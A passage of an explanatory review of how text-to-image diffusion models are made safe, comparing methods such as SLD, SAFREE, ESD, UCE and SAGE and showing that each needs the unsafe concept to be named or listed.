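# Naming and Discovering Unsafe Concepts in the Safety Alignment of Diffusion Models

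## How text-to-image diffusion models are made safe

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description (the prompt) by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Such models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures scraped from the web. These collections contain pornography and other offensive material, so the models learn to depict it. In this field, safety alignment means altering the model or the system around it so that it stops producing harmful images and still does well on ordinary requests. Most methods require someone to specify in advance what to suppress, either by typing in a term such as "nudity" or "violence" or by supplying examples.

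Diffusion models can produce harmful images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied Stable Diffusion, an openly released model trained on more than two billion English image-caption pairs, including those the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. The researchers prompted it with phrases such as "japanese body" for 50 countries and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity; for Japan, the figure was over 75%. The training data had the same skew, and 90% of the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body" were explicit.

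### From prompt to image

A network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors (embeddings), which tend to be close together for phrases with similar meanings. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Among newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with the language model T5, while Qwen-Image takes its embeddings from a model that handles both text and pictures, according to *DiTailed* (Taioli et al., 2026).

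The embeddings then guide a second network, the denoiser. To train it, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The training error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise, the sampler subtracts a portion of the estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times. Because the early steps set the composition before later steps fill in the detail, Schramowski and colleagues start their intervention after the first few steps when they want to preserve the picture's layout.

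Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, called its latent, using the approach from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A decoder expands the latent into pixels only after the last step, so a safety filter has no finished picture to inspect partway through.

The embeddings reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, such a layer forms a query vector Q from the image features and compares it with key vectors K made from the words of the prompt. The comparison yields weights, and the layer uses them to mix value vectors V, also made from the words:

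softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key vector. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, describe the keys as settling where in the picture a concept goes and the values as supplying what it looks like. Two weight matrices in each layer produce the keys and values, and several safety methods edit only those.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image features and then expands them again. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) describes the switch, from version 3 on, to a transformer, the architecture used in language models. Much of the safety research still uses version 1.4, so a method built around particular U-Net layers may need reworking for current generators.

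### Classifier-free guidance

Safety research leans heavily on one further device. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to make a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely without a separate image classifier to steer it. During training they blank out the instruction at random, with a fixed probability, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with an instruction and without one. In a text-to-image model the instruction is the prompt. At every generation step the network runs twice on the same noisy latent z, once with the prompt p and once without, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

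guided noise = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here ε(z, p) is the noise predicted with the prompt and ε(z) the noise predicted without it. The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution, which the guidance scale s multiplies. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 the result also moves away from the unprompted prediction (*Generative Models*, 2026). Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generate their test images at s = 7.5, which gives 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, equal to s − 1. Stronger guidance makes the images from one prompt more alike.

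In the formula, p can also be something the user doesn't want. If p is "violence", the term in brackets is a direction towards violent images, and the sampler can subtract it instead of adding it. Schramowski and colleagues used this idea to introduce safety guidance, which steers the denoising steps away from harmful content named in a text description without changing the model's weights.

### Concepts and harm categories

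A concept is anything a model can depict and a person could point to, such as an object, an act, an artistic style or a kind of scene. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) also counts abstractions such as "freedom" as concepts. The target concept is the one a safety method is meant to suppress.

Schramowski and colleagues sorted inappropriate images into seven broad categories of harm: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They started from an existing definition of inappropriate data, roughly anything that might offend, insult or threaten someone who looks at it directly, or make them anxious, and considered only pictures of tangible acts. Most later papers use the same seven categories, although Schramowski and colleagues warned that inappropriateness goes beyond them, varies between cultures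 and keeps changing.

A category such as "illegal activity" is a label for an open-ended set of concepts. A viewer can point to a man climbing through a window in a picture, but whether this is a burglary or a tenant who has lost his keys depends on the rest of the scene. A method that receives only the category label has to rely on the model's own associations to fill in the set of concepts.

### Where a safety method can act

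The earliest step developers can take is to filter the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual material before they trained the denoiser, but they did not filter the text encoder's training data. Schramowski and colleagues found that the new model still produced nude images in the same skewed pattern as version 1.4. It did so less often than version 1.4 alone, but more often than version 1.4 with safety guidance. Retraining a large model on cleaner data also takes a lot of computation, as Wei and colleagues point out, so it is a poor way to fix problems found after release.

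A prompt filter takes far less computation. It can refuse a request before generation starts, but it checks only the words. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on collections of unsafe prompts about nudity and violence, many deliberately worded to evade safeguards. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, an ordinary text classifier caught about 25% of the unsafe ones, and Latent Guard, a filter that examines the prompt's embedding, caught 40 to 43%.

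Other methods change the model itself. Some retrain the text encoder to move the embedding of an unsafe prompt towards a safe target, which is a harmless concept or embedding that many papers call an "anchor". The denoiser is unchanged but receives a harmless embedding. Others change the denoiser's weights, either by training it further or by directly calculating new values for its cross-attention matrices. Concept erasure is the common name for changing the weights of either network so that the model no longer produces a target concept.

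During generation, a method can steer the denoising steps, as safety guidance does, or halt them. Li and colleagues built a detector that halts them. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it compares the denoiser's internal activations with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance already computes, and then decides once whether to stop. On five generators, including U-Nets and transformers, it caught between 92% and 96% of the unsafe prompts at the same 5% false-alarm rate, and stopping early saved over 60% of the generation time on the images it blocked. This method also requires the unsafe concept to be specified in advance, because each generator and each "defender-specified risk concept" needs its own detector, which the researchers fit on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones.

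The last safeguard is the output filter. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker, an image classifier that withholds finished images it classifies as unsafe. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checker off, and Schramowski and colleagues found that the website Lexica was generating images of a kind the checker would have withheld. Every external filter on an openly released model has this serious weakness, which is one reason for the interest in changing the model's weights. Those changes remain when someone copies the model, at least until they retrain it.

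### How researchers measure the result

The usual test for harm is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues gathered them by searching Lexica's gallery with 26 keywords and phrases for the seven categories and taking the prompts behind the closest images. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. This percentage, the share of generated images that a detector flags as unsafe, is called the harmful rate, or the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial.

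These numbers depend on the detector and on which of its labels researchers count. notai-tech's *NudeNet* detects faces and body parts, covered or exposed, and gives each detection one of 18 labels, a score and a bounding box. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, whereas Yousaf and colleagues, in one comparison, also included body parts such as bellies and armpits. Bellies and armpits made up 279 of the 613 detections they listed for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet totals from different papers are therefore comparable only if they cover the same labels.

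Q16 covers the other categories. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) introduced it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. They tuned CLIP on photographs from a collection that about 2,700 people had rated from morally bad to morally good, using the 962 with low ratings as examples of inappropriate content and the 712 with high ratings as counterexamples. Q16 is named after a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend or cause anxiety. Its developers acknowledge that what it flags as inappropriate reflects the people who chose and rated the photographs. It also tends to flag harmless images. In the *Safe Latent Diffusion* experiments, which combined Q16 with NudeNet, 9% of images were still flagged at the strongest safety setting, and the researchers estimated that the false alarm rate was about the same.

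Two further scores check that the model still works on harmless prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. It passes both through an image-recognition network, takes the mean m and covariance C of the resulting features for each set, and computes

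FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower score is better, but the calculation doesn't use the prompt, so a model can score well with realistic pictures of the wrong thing. CLIPScore, which does use the prompt, was defined by Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) in *CLIPScore* as 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are CLIP's embeddings of the text and the image. Safety papers seem to leave out the 2.5 and multiply the cosine by 100. Yousaf and colleagues, for instance, report 26.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which would be a cosine of 0.265, within the range of zero to about 0.4 that Hessel and colleagues generally saw. The score measures overall resemblance between the image and the prompt, and can miss a wrong colour or number of objects.

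### The requirement of a named target

A method can do very well on these measures once it is told which concept to target. Yousaf and colleagues' method, SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), retrains the text encoder on 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts about sexual content and uses the embedding of the word "nudity" in its training objective. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the average attack success rate from 67.6% to 1.2%, while CLIPScore barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.4. To cover violence, hate and other categories as well, the researchers had to add 8,931 prompt pairs and more words, including "blood" and "politics".

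One limitation they list is that the method "requires explicit specification of the target unsafe concept", both in training and in use. As future work, they suggest extending it to automatically discover, locate and suppress a broader set of unsafe concepts, while accounting for conflicts in which suppressing one category may amplify another. The question is how much of this other researchers have already developed, often while working on something else, and whether their methods would work together.

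## Where each method needs the unsafe concept named

A safety method can use the name of an unsafe concept at up to four points. Developers may need the name to collect training pairs, each consisting of an unsafe prompt and a harmless counterpart. They may also use it to set the direction in which the method pushes the model's predictions or embeddings away from the concept, or to set the safe target it moves them towards. The name usually also determines which detector scores the result. The earliest methods needed little more than a typed word, whereas SAGE also needs thousands of prompt pairs.

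### Steering away from a named text

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the 2022 method that introduced safety guidance, takes the name as a line of text. Schramowski and colleagues added a term γ to the classifier-free guidance formula:

guided noise = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z)]

As before, z is the noisy latent, p the prompt and s the guidance scale. The text u names the unsafe concepts. The sampler subtracts the bracket in the second line, which is the direction towards u. By default, u is a string of 20 terms that the researchers modelled on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. It starts with "hate, harassment, violence" and continues with narrower terms such as "theft", "drug use" and "obscene gestures". Anyone can change what the method suppresses by editing the string.

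The factor μ sets the strength of the push separately for each value in the latent. Where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for u by at least a small threshold, μ is zero and the guidance does not change that value. A momentum term then strengthens the push in directions that persist from one step to the next.

SLD is now mainly of historical interest, because prompts written to evade safeguards get past it easily. When Yousaf and colleagues tested it at its medium setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the average attack success rate for sexual content only from 67.6% to 59.8%.

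Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, moved the intervention from the noise predictions to the prompt's embeddings. An adversarial prompt may be gibberish to a human reader, but it still has to pass through the text encoder, so they looked for the unsafe meaning there. The user supplies a few phrases for each unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. Their embeddings become the columns of a matrix C, and from C the method computes a projection:

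P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

Multiplying a vector p by P gives the part of it that the unsafe phrases can account for. The remainder is (I − P)p, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, if the unsafe phrases all lie along the horizontal axis, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The unsafe concept is named in C, and everything else in the calculation comes from the prompt.

SAFREE applies the projection only to suspicious words. It leaves out each word in turn, averages the embeddings of the others and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe space. If leaving out a word gives a distance more than 1% above the average distance for the other words, that word was probably pulling the prompt towards the unsafe concept, so SAFREE replaces its embedding with the projected one. A second projection keeps the result within the space of the prompt's embeddings, so the denoiser still receives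 coherent input.

Yoon and colleagues reported that the method reduced the success rate of attacks aiming for nudity from 83.1% to 11.4% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts. Yousaf and colleagues measured a 76.6% success rate against the same method on Ring-A-Bell, but they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, and perhaps different prompts or detector settings. Neither figure alone is strong evidence of how well the method works.

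Yoon and colleagues consider it an advantage that users choose the words, since people differ in what they find distressing. They point out that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder might want to avoid skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes, which a general list of harms is unlikely to include.

### Writing the name into the weights

Concept erasure makes the change permanent. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the denoiser to produce images x with a new probability:

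Pr_new(x) ∝ Pr(x) / Pr(c | x)^η

The name is c, a short description such as "nudity". Pr(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that the description fits the image. Because it is in the denominator, the better an image fits the description, the rarer it becomes, and η controls by how much. Applying Bayes' rule and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this aim into a target for the noise prediction:

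ε_new(z, c) ← ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The noise predictions on the right-hand side come from a frozen copy of the original model. The bracketed term is the classifier-free guidance term with its sign reversed, so the new model learns to steer away from nudity when the prompt contains the word "nudity". ESD needs no image dataset because it trains on partly denoised pictures of c that the model generates itself, and a thousand updates with one picture each are enough.

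The developers also have to choose which layers to train. For an artist's style, ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, so the edit takes effect when the artist's name is in the prompt. For nudity, it changes the layers other than cross-attention, because the model often depicts nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. ESD therefore uses the concept's name to identify it during training, even when the aim is to suppress the concept in prompts that don't include the name.

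Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, found a way to skip the training. Their method, UCE, calculates new key and value matrices for each cross-attention layer. Let W₀ be one of the old matrices, W its replacement, E a list of concepts to edit and R a list of concepts to retain. UCE minimises a sum of squared errors:

Σ_E ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ_R ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

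Here c is the embedding of a listed concept. The first sum asks W to give each concept in E a new output v\*, and the second asks it to leave the outputs for R as they were. As in ordinary least-squares regression, the minimum has an exact formula:

W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + Σ_R W₀ccᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_R ccᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute and needs a name for each concept in E, plus a text that defines the safe target v\*. For "nudity", this text is the empty prompt, so v\* is W₀ times the empty prompt's embedding. For the artist Kelly McKernan, it is the word "art". The names in R also matter, because a word on neither list shifts to the extent that its embedding overlaps with those in E. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes this kind of side effect in methods that map an unwanted concept to a neutral one, where erasing "nudity"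 also worsens pictures of a "woman" or a "person".

Later work refined these edits but still needed a list of concepts. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closest to an automatic search. After a first UCE edit, it calculates embeddings that still make the edited model generate the erased concept, erases those too, and repeats the cycle three times for inappropriate concepts. This search can find new embeddings that still produce nudity, but it can't find a concept that nobody listed. *SPEED* (2025), another method with an exact formula, still takes a list of concepts to erase, each with its own safe target, and a list to retain. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues against using one fixed neutral target for every concept, but it defines concept erasure itself as starting from a textual description of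 the undesirable concepts.

It is not always clear what such an edit has done to the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making the concept less likely and interfering with the guidance that leads the model to it. ESD's probability formula describes the first. UCE seems closer to the second, since it edits only the matrices through which the prompt's words reach the image. In both cases, someone has to name the concept.

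### SAGE, term by term

SAGE extends DES, which Ahn and Jung introduced in 2025, and keeps its safety and utility losses. Both methods retrain only the text encoder. In SAGE, the unsafe concept first enters through the training data, 6,911 prompt pairs from the sexual category of a collection called CoPro. Yousaf and colleagues train on these pairs for two passes in batches of 128, or only about 108 updates.

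The safety loss has two terms, both built on the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

L_u = average of [1 − cos(ũ, t)]

L_n = 1 − cos(ñ, e₀)

A tilde marks an embedding from the encoder being trained. In the first term, ũ is the embedding of an unsafe prompt and t is a safe target vector that the developers compute beforehand, so the term pulls the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards t. The second term acts directly on the name, with ñ as the embedding of the word "nudity" and e₀ as a neutral embedding. As training reduces L_n, ñ moves towards e₀ and the model stops associating the word with its original meaning.

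The utility loss is supposed to protect harmless prompts, but it too contains the name:

L_util = average of [1 − cos(s̃, s)] + [1 − cos(s̃ + αn/‖n‖, s)]

Here s is the original embedding of a safe prompt, s̃ is its current embedding, n is the "nudity" vector and α scales n. The first bracket keeps the safe prompt's embedding where it was. The second adds some "nudity" to the current embedding and requires the sum to point the same way as the original. This second bracket is smallest when the safe embedding has moved slightly away from "nudity", so that adding the vector brings it back. This helps because even harmless prompts can have a component along the nudity direction.

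Yousaf and colleagues added two terms to stop the encoder from blurring distinctions between harmless prompts, a side effect they had found in DES and similar methods. One term measures the spread of the embeddings, meaning their average squared distance from their mean, and penalises the encoder if this falls below the original value. It doesn't use the name. The other takes each harmless prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder and rewards the new encoder for keeping the same pattern of similarities among them. On its own, this could restore the old associations with nudity along with the useful ones. SAGE therefore shifts every embedding before comparing them:

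shifted embedding = T(p) + α · T₀("nudity")

T is the encoder being trained, T₀ is the original encoder, and α is 1. The training objective is the sum of the safety loss, the utility loss and these two terms, with weights on all but the safety loss.

To test the shift, Yousaf and colleagues trained a version without it. The average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, while CLIPScore improved by a negligible 0.1. This comparison doesn't show how SAGE would perform without a named concept, since the prompt pairs, L_n and L_util all still specified sexual content. The shift may well help, but the comparison is weak evidence for that too. Most of the increase came from Ring-A-Bell, where successful attacks rose from 3 to 15 of 107 prompts (2.8% to 14.0%). Changing the number of neighbours while keeping the word raised the average by a similar amount, to 3.8% with 5 neighbours and 4.1%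 with 75. The researchers chose 15 neighbours because that gave the lowest rate.

To extend SAGE to other harms, Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 prompt pairs from CoPro's violence and illegal categories and used words such as "blood", as well as "nudity", for the shift. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged fell from 30.1% to 1.4% across the six harm categories other than sexual content.

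Some of these categories had no prompt pairs of their own, yet hate fell from 20.4% to 0.0% and self-harm from 35.8% to 0.3%. This is some evidence that a method can suppress more than its developers specify, perhaps because the categories share content such as blood and weapons. It could also mean that the encoder now pushes a wide range of prompts towards bland images. CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9, which is consistent with the second explanation, since it fell by only 0.1 when SAGE targeted only sexual content on version 1.4.

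### The name in the detector

A detector doesn't usually affect what the model generates, but it determines what counts as success. *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (2024) aims to remove sexual, violent and racist content, but uses the single keyword "nudity" to identify all of it. The evaluation generates images from the whole I2P set and counts the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds. An image of a stabbing therefore counts as safe if NudeNet finds no exposed body parts in it. Because the method and the evaluation both define unsafe content as nudity, the score can't show whether violent and racist content remains.

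Yousaf and colleagues avoided this problem by switching from NudeNet to Q16 when they extended SAGE. A broader detector can show that a method has missed something, but it doesn't specify what the method should suppress.

### Why the formulas need a name

Each objective compares the model under a stated condition with the same model under no condition or a substitute, and the difference determines which way the method moves. If the developers leave the condition blank, the formulas still work, but they return the original model or something close to it. The table shows this for each method. It also gives the attack success rates that Yousaf and colleagues reported for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts.

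| Method | Where the name is | Result if it is blank | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 78.0% |
| SLD, strong setting | The text u | γ is zero | 61.6% |
| SAFREE | The columns of C | There is nothing to project out | 44.3% |
| UCE | The edit list E | The old matrix W₀ already has zero error | 23.6% |
| ESD | The description c | The target is the original unprompted prediction | 15.4% |
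| SAGE | The pairs and the "nudity" vector | The original encoder already minimises the remaining terms | 0.9% |
| DES | The pairs and the "nudity" vector | The original encoder already minimises the remaining terms | 0.5% |

The model's original training objective doesn't favor safe images over unsafe ones. It rewards accurate noise prediction equally for a picture of a stabbing and a picture of a birthday party. The preference has to come from outside the model, and in the methods above, a person supplies it by typing words or collecting prompts.

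The two methods with the lowest rates in the table also receive the most information about the target. This suggests that the field has made safety methods more effective without making them less dependent on a named target. The extra information may not be the cause of their lower rates, however, since the methods differ in many other ways.

### Examples instead of words

An alternative is to give the method examples of what to avoid. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a set of unsafe images because, they say, text prompts depend on a limited choice of words and "may miss undesired content". On a poster about the work, they say that all earlier methods relied on text prompts and that none had built negative guidance from unsafe examples alone.

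The method starts from the fact that a denoiser, at any step, can estimate what the finished picture will look like. Ideally this estimate D is an average over all the training pictures that could be under the noise, with more weight on the likelier ones. If one divides the training pictures into safe and unsafe, D is a weighted average of two estimates, D_safe and D_unsafe. Solving for the safe one gives

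D_safe = D + β · (D − D_unsafe)

where β is the odds that the picture under the noise is unsafe. If the chance is one in five, the odds are 1 to 4 and β is 0.25. The formula has the same shape as classifier-free guidance, with D_unsafe in the place of a named condition.

Nobody can compute D_unsafe exactly, because that would require a safety label for every training picture. Kim and colleagues approximate it with a weighted average of their example images, giving more weight to images that are more likely to resemble the current latent once noise is added. They estimate β from the same probabilities, multiplied by a hand-chosen constant. They apply the correction only in the early steps, because a blend of example images disturbs the fine detail later.

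MMA-Diffusion's adversarial nudity prompts had a 96.2% attack success rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE, which uses a list of phrases, reduced the rate to 60.1%, and the safe denoiser, which uses example images, reduced it to 63.3%. Using both reduced it to 46.9%. Example images can therefore work about as well as a list of phrases, and they seem to catch some things the phrases miss. They can also specify something that no phrase describes well, such as a particular photograph the model has memorised.

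The example images still serve as a list of what to avoid. If a noisy picture is unlike all the examples, the estimate of β is tiny, and the text-to-image version of the method sets it to zero below a cutoff. An unsafe concept with no similar example gets no correction, much as an unlisted word gets none from SLD. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts the idea to models that generate text, explicitly assumes that a practitioner "can enumerate a modest set of sequences to avoid". Work on images has continued to use examples, most recently in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

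### A scorer instead of words

The other apparent exception replaces the list with a function that rates images. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define a safety function g that gives safer images a higher score. At selected denoising steps, their method estimates the finished image x̂ from the current latent z and the prompt's embedding e. It then adjusts the embedding in the direction that would raise the score:

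e ← e + ρ · ∇ₑ g(x̂(z, e))

Here ∇ₑ is the gradient with respect to the embedding, and ρ sets the size of the adjustment. The formula contains no unsafe text, and the method needs no prompt pairs or example images.

The unsafe concept still has to be named when someone chooses g. For nudity, Na and colleagues set g to the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the labels that count as nudity. For violence, g is the negative CLIP score between the image and a violence-related text that they write in advance. To remove an artist's style, they subtract the image's CLIP score for the artist's name from its score for the word "art". If g doesn't respond to a concept, its gradient doesn't steer the method away from that concept.

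In the nudity experiments, NudeNet both steers image generation and scores the main results. A method guided by a detector may satisfy it without removing what a person would object to, so Na and colleagues also checked the images with a different classifier. For violence, they used the language model GPT-4o to rate the images. At the method's strictest setting, the share of images rated safe on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts rose from 4% to 77% for Stable Diffusion XL, from 12% to 68% for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 11% to 70% for Flux. The gradient calculation increased the graphics memory needed to generate four images at once from 8 gigabytes to 45, or to 23 at half precision.

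Scorers have an advantage for broad categories. DUO, a method that trains the model on pairs of unsafe and safe images, was the strongest existing method against nudity but did less well against violence. Na and colleagues suggest that violence takes too many forms for a training set to cover. Their single text describing violence worked better, presumably because CLIP associates it with many kinds of scene that nobody had to list.

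The scorer doesn't need to be perfectly calibrated either. In a two-dimensional simulation, Na and colleagues used a function that ranked outcomes correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. Using it to adjust the embedding still gave results close to the true safe distribution, whereas using it to push the noisy image directly gave results further from that distribution.

The formula does not require g to represent a named concept. It could be a classifier trained on people's general judgements of pictures, as Q16 was, or a reward model, which learns to predict what people prefer. Either would be a more genuine exception to the need for a named concept than using example images, because people would judge harm without naming each harmful thing. Na and colleagues used Q16, but only as a second check on their violence results.

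## Choosing and wording the list, and what it misses

Almost every method described so far needs someone to write a list, even if it has only one word. Developers have to choose the terms, how specific to make them and when to stop. Researchers often copy these choices from earlier work. For example, *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave every method in its main comparison the 20 terms that came with SLD in 2022, and tested changes to the wording in an appendix.

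### Different words for the same harms

Xiang and colleagues ran SLD and SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the default list and three alternatives, which used synonyms, more abstract terms and more detailed terms respectively. They took 3,443 prompts on subjects such as pornography, gore and illegal activity from T2VSafetyBench, which was written for testing video generators. An image counted as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. Without any safety method, 58.3% of images counted as harmful.

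| Wording of the list | SLD | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.2% | 41.5% |
| Synonyms | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Abstract | 26.9% | 49.4% |
| Detailed | 19.1% | 41.1% |

Replacing the default terms with synonyms reduced SLD's harmful rate by about two fifths. With this many prompts, a difference of ten percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment tested only one list of each kind, so it doesn't show that synonyms are better in general. The paper doesn't print the three alternative lists, so readers can't check what was different about the best one.

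The ranking also depends on the method, so a list that works well for one may not suit another. Detailed terms helped SLD but made almost no difference to SAFREE. When Xiang and colleagues combined SLD with their own technique, which picks one harm category at each denoising step, detailed terms did best (7.9%) and synonyms came third (10.6%).

In a separate experiment, Xiang and colleagues gave SLD only the terms for the category being tested, and this time they printed the lists. On 500 prompts about sex, 67.2% of images were harmful without SLD and 12.2% were harmful when SLD was given only the phrase "sexual content". The sexual terms from the default list reduced this to 3.2%, and a longer set written by a GPT model, with terms such as "pornography" and "fetish", reduced it to 2.8%. On 500 prompts about violence, the category name left 12.2% of images harmful, the default terms 6.2%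 and the GPT-written set 5.8%. A few concrete terms worked much better than the category name, but adding more terms helped only slightly.

This pattern disappeared when the list covered all seven categories. On the prompts about sex, the seven category names left 42.9% of images harmful, the default 20 terms left 48.8%, and 42 narrower terms left 25.8%. These rates are much higher because terms for different categories interfere with one another, which a later section covers.

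Wording matters partly because a term's influence on SLD depends on the pictures the model associates with it, which may differ a lot from its dictionary meaning. "Harassment" probably appears in few captions, and the pictures with those captions probably vary widely, so the term may contribute only a weak direction.

Developers can have a language model write the list, but they still have to choose between the results. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen3-8B each write a complete list for their method, which pairs every unsafe term with a harmless counterpart. On one set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 17.6% with ChatGPT's list, 9.4% with Gemini's and 12.8% with Qwen's, compared with 80.2% for the unprotected model. All three lists worked, but none was best on all three sets of prompts tested.

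### Why one word covers a concept poorly

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, describe a keyword as a "narrow point estimate" of a concept. To illustrate this, they mixed random noise into the embedding of the prompt "nudity" and generated 100 images at each noise level. With no noise, NudeNet detected nudity in all 100 images. It detected nudity in 91 images at a noise ratio of 0.3, 48 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8.

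Most of these altered embeddings presumably don't correspond to any English word, yet many of them still produce nudity. The concept covers a region of the embedding space, and the word "nudity" is one point in that region. An edit at that point also affects nearby embeddings, as UCE's formula implies, but the developers have little control over how far the effect reaches. It can miss some embeddings that produce nudity and still damage neighbouring concepts, as erasing "man" damages "woman".

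Their remedy, diversified unlearning, replaces the keyword with a set of phrases that use it in different contexts. For methods that train the denoiser's noise predictions, the goal is to minimise

average over contexts c of ‖ε_new(z, c + t) − ε(z, c + a)‖²

where t is the target concept, a is the safe target, ε is the original model's prediction and ε_new is the prediction of the model in training. If the target is "Barack Obama" and the safe target is "a man", the new model learns to respond to "Barack Obama waving" as the old one responded to "a man waving". The word "waving" is in both phrases, so the training doesn't push the model to change how it depicts waving.

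For nudity, the phrases include "nudity man", "nudity portrait" and "nudity torso". ChatGPT suggests the contexts, and the researchers then generate several images from each phrase and keep only those phrases that reliably produce the target. A few phrases may be enough. In a test with the actor Henry Cavill, an automatic score of how closely the images resembled him fell from 8.2 out of 100 with ordinary ESD to 0.35 with five phrases and 0.05 with 50. Very elaborate phrases worked less well, and Pham and colleagues suggest that the other details obscure the name.

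NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts. Diversifying the keyword reduced the count from 377 to 212 for ESD and from 253 to 196 for UCE, but the count rose from 39 to 49 for ACE, the strongest erasure method in the comparison. The improvement for ESD may not come entirely from the phrases, because Pham and colleagues also trained the cross-attention layers, whereas ESD normally trains the other layers to remove nudity.

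A more basic limitation is that a list of phrases built around a concept's name can miss descriptions of the concept. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character "Mario" and then described him without his name, as a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache and blue overalls. After ordinary ESD, images from plain prompts with his name scored 9.8 out of 100 for resemblance to Mario, while images from the description scored 48.5. Diversified ESD lowered the first score to 0.5 but raised the second to 59.1. Diversifying also increased the resemblance in images from the description for UCE and ACE, but reduced it for two other methods. The training phrases for ESD all contained the word "Mario", so they did not cover ways to ask for the character without using his name.

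### When a whole category is missing

A list can also omit an entire kind of harm. Park and colleagues studied how much of a missing category a method would still remove when given only the other categories. They used ChatGPT to write 30 terms for each of the seven usual categories, such as "ambush" and "hostage" for violence and "smuggling" and "tax evasion" for illegal activity. They then used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to turn each term into a vector of 768 numbers.

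The researchers then left out one category at a time. From the 180 terms in the other six, they calculated the k directions that together capture as much of the vectors as possible. These directions form the columns of a matrix U and span a subspace, much like the one SAFREE builds from its unsafe phrases. For a set of terms S with embeddings e, the coverage is the average share of each vector's squared length that lies in the subspace:

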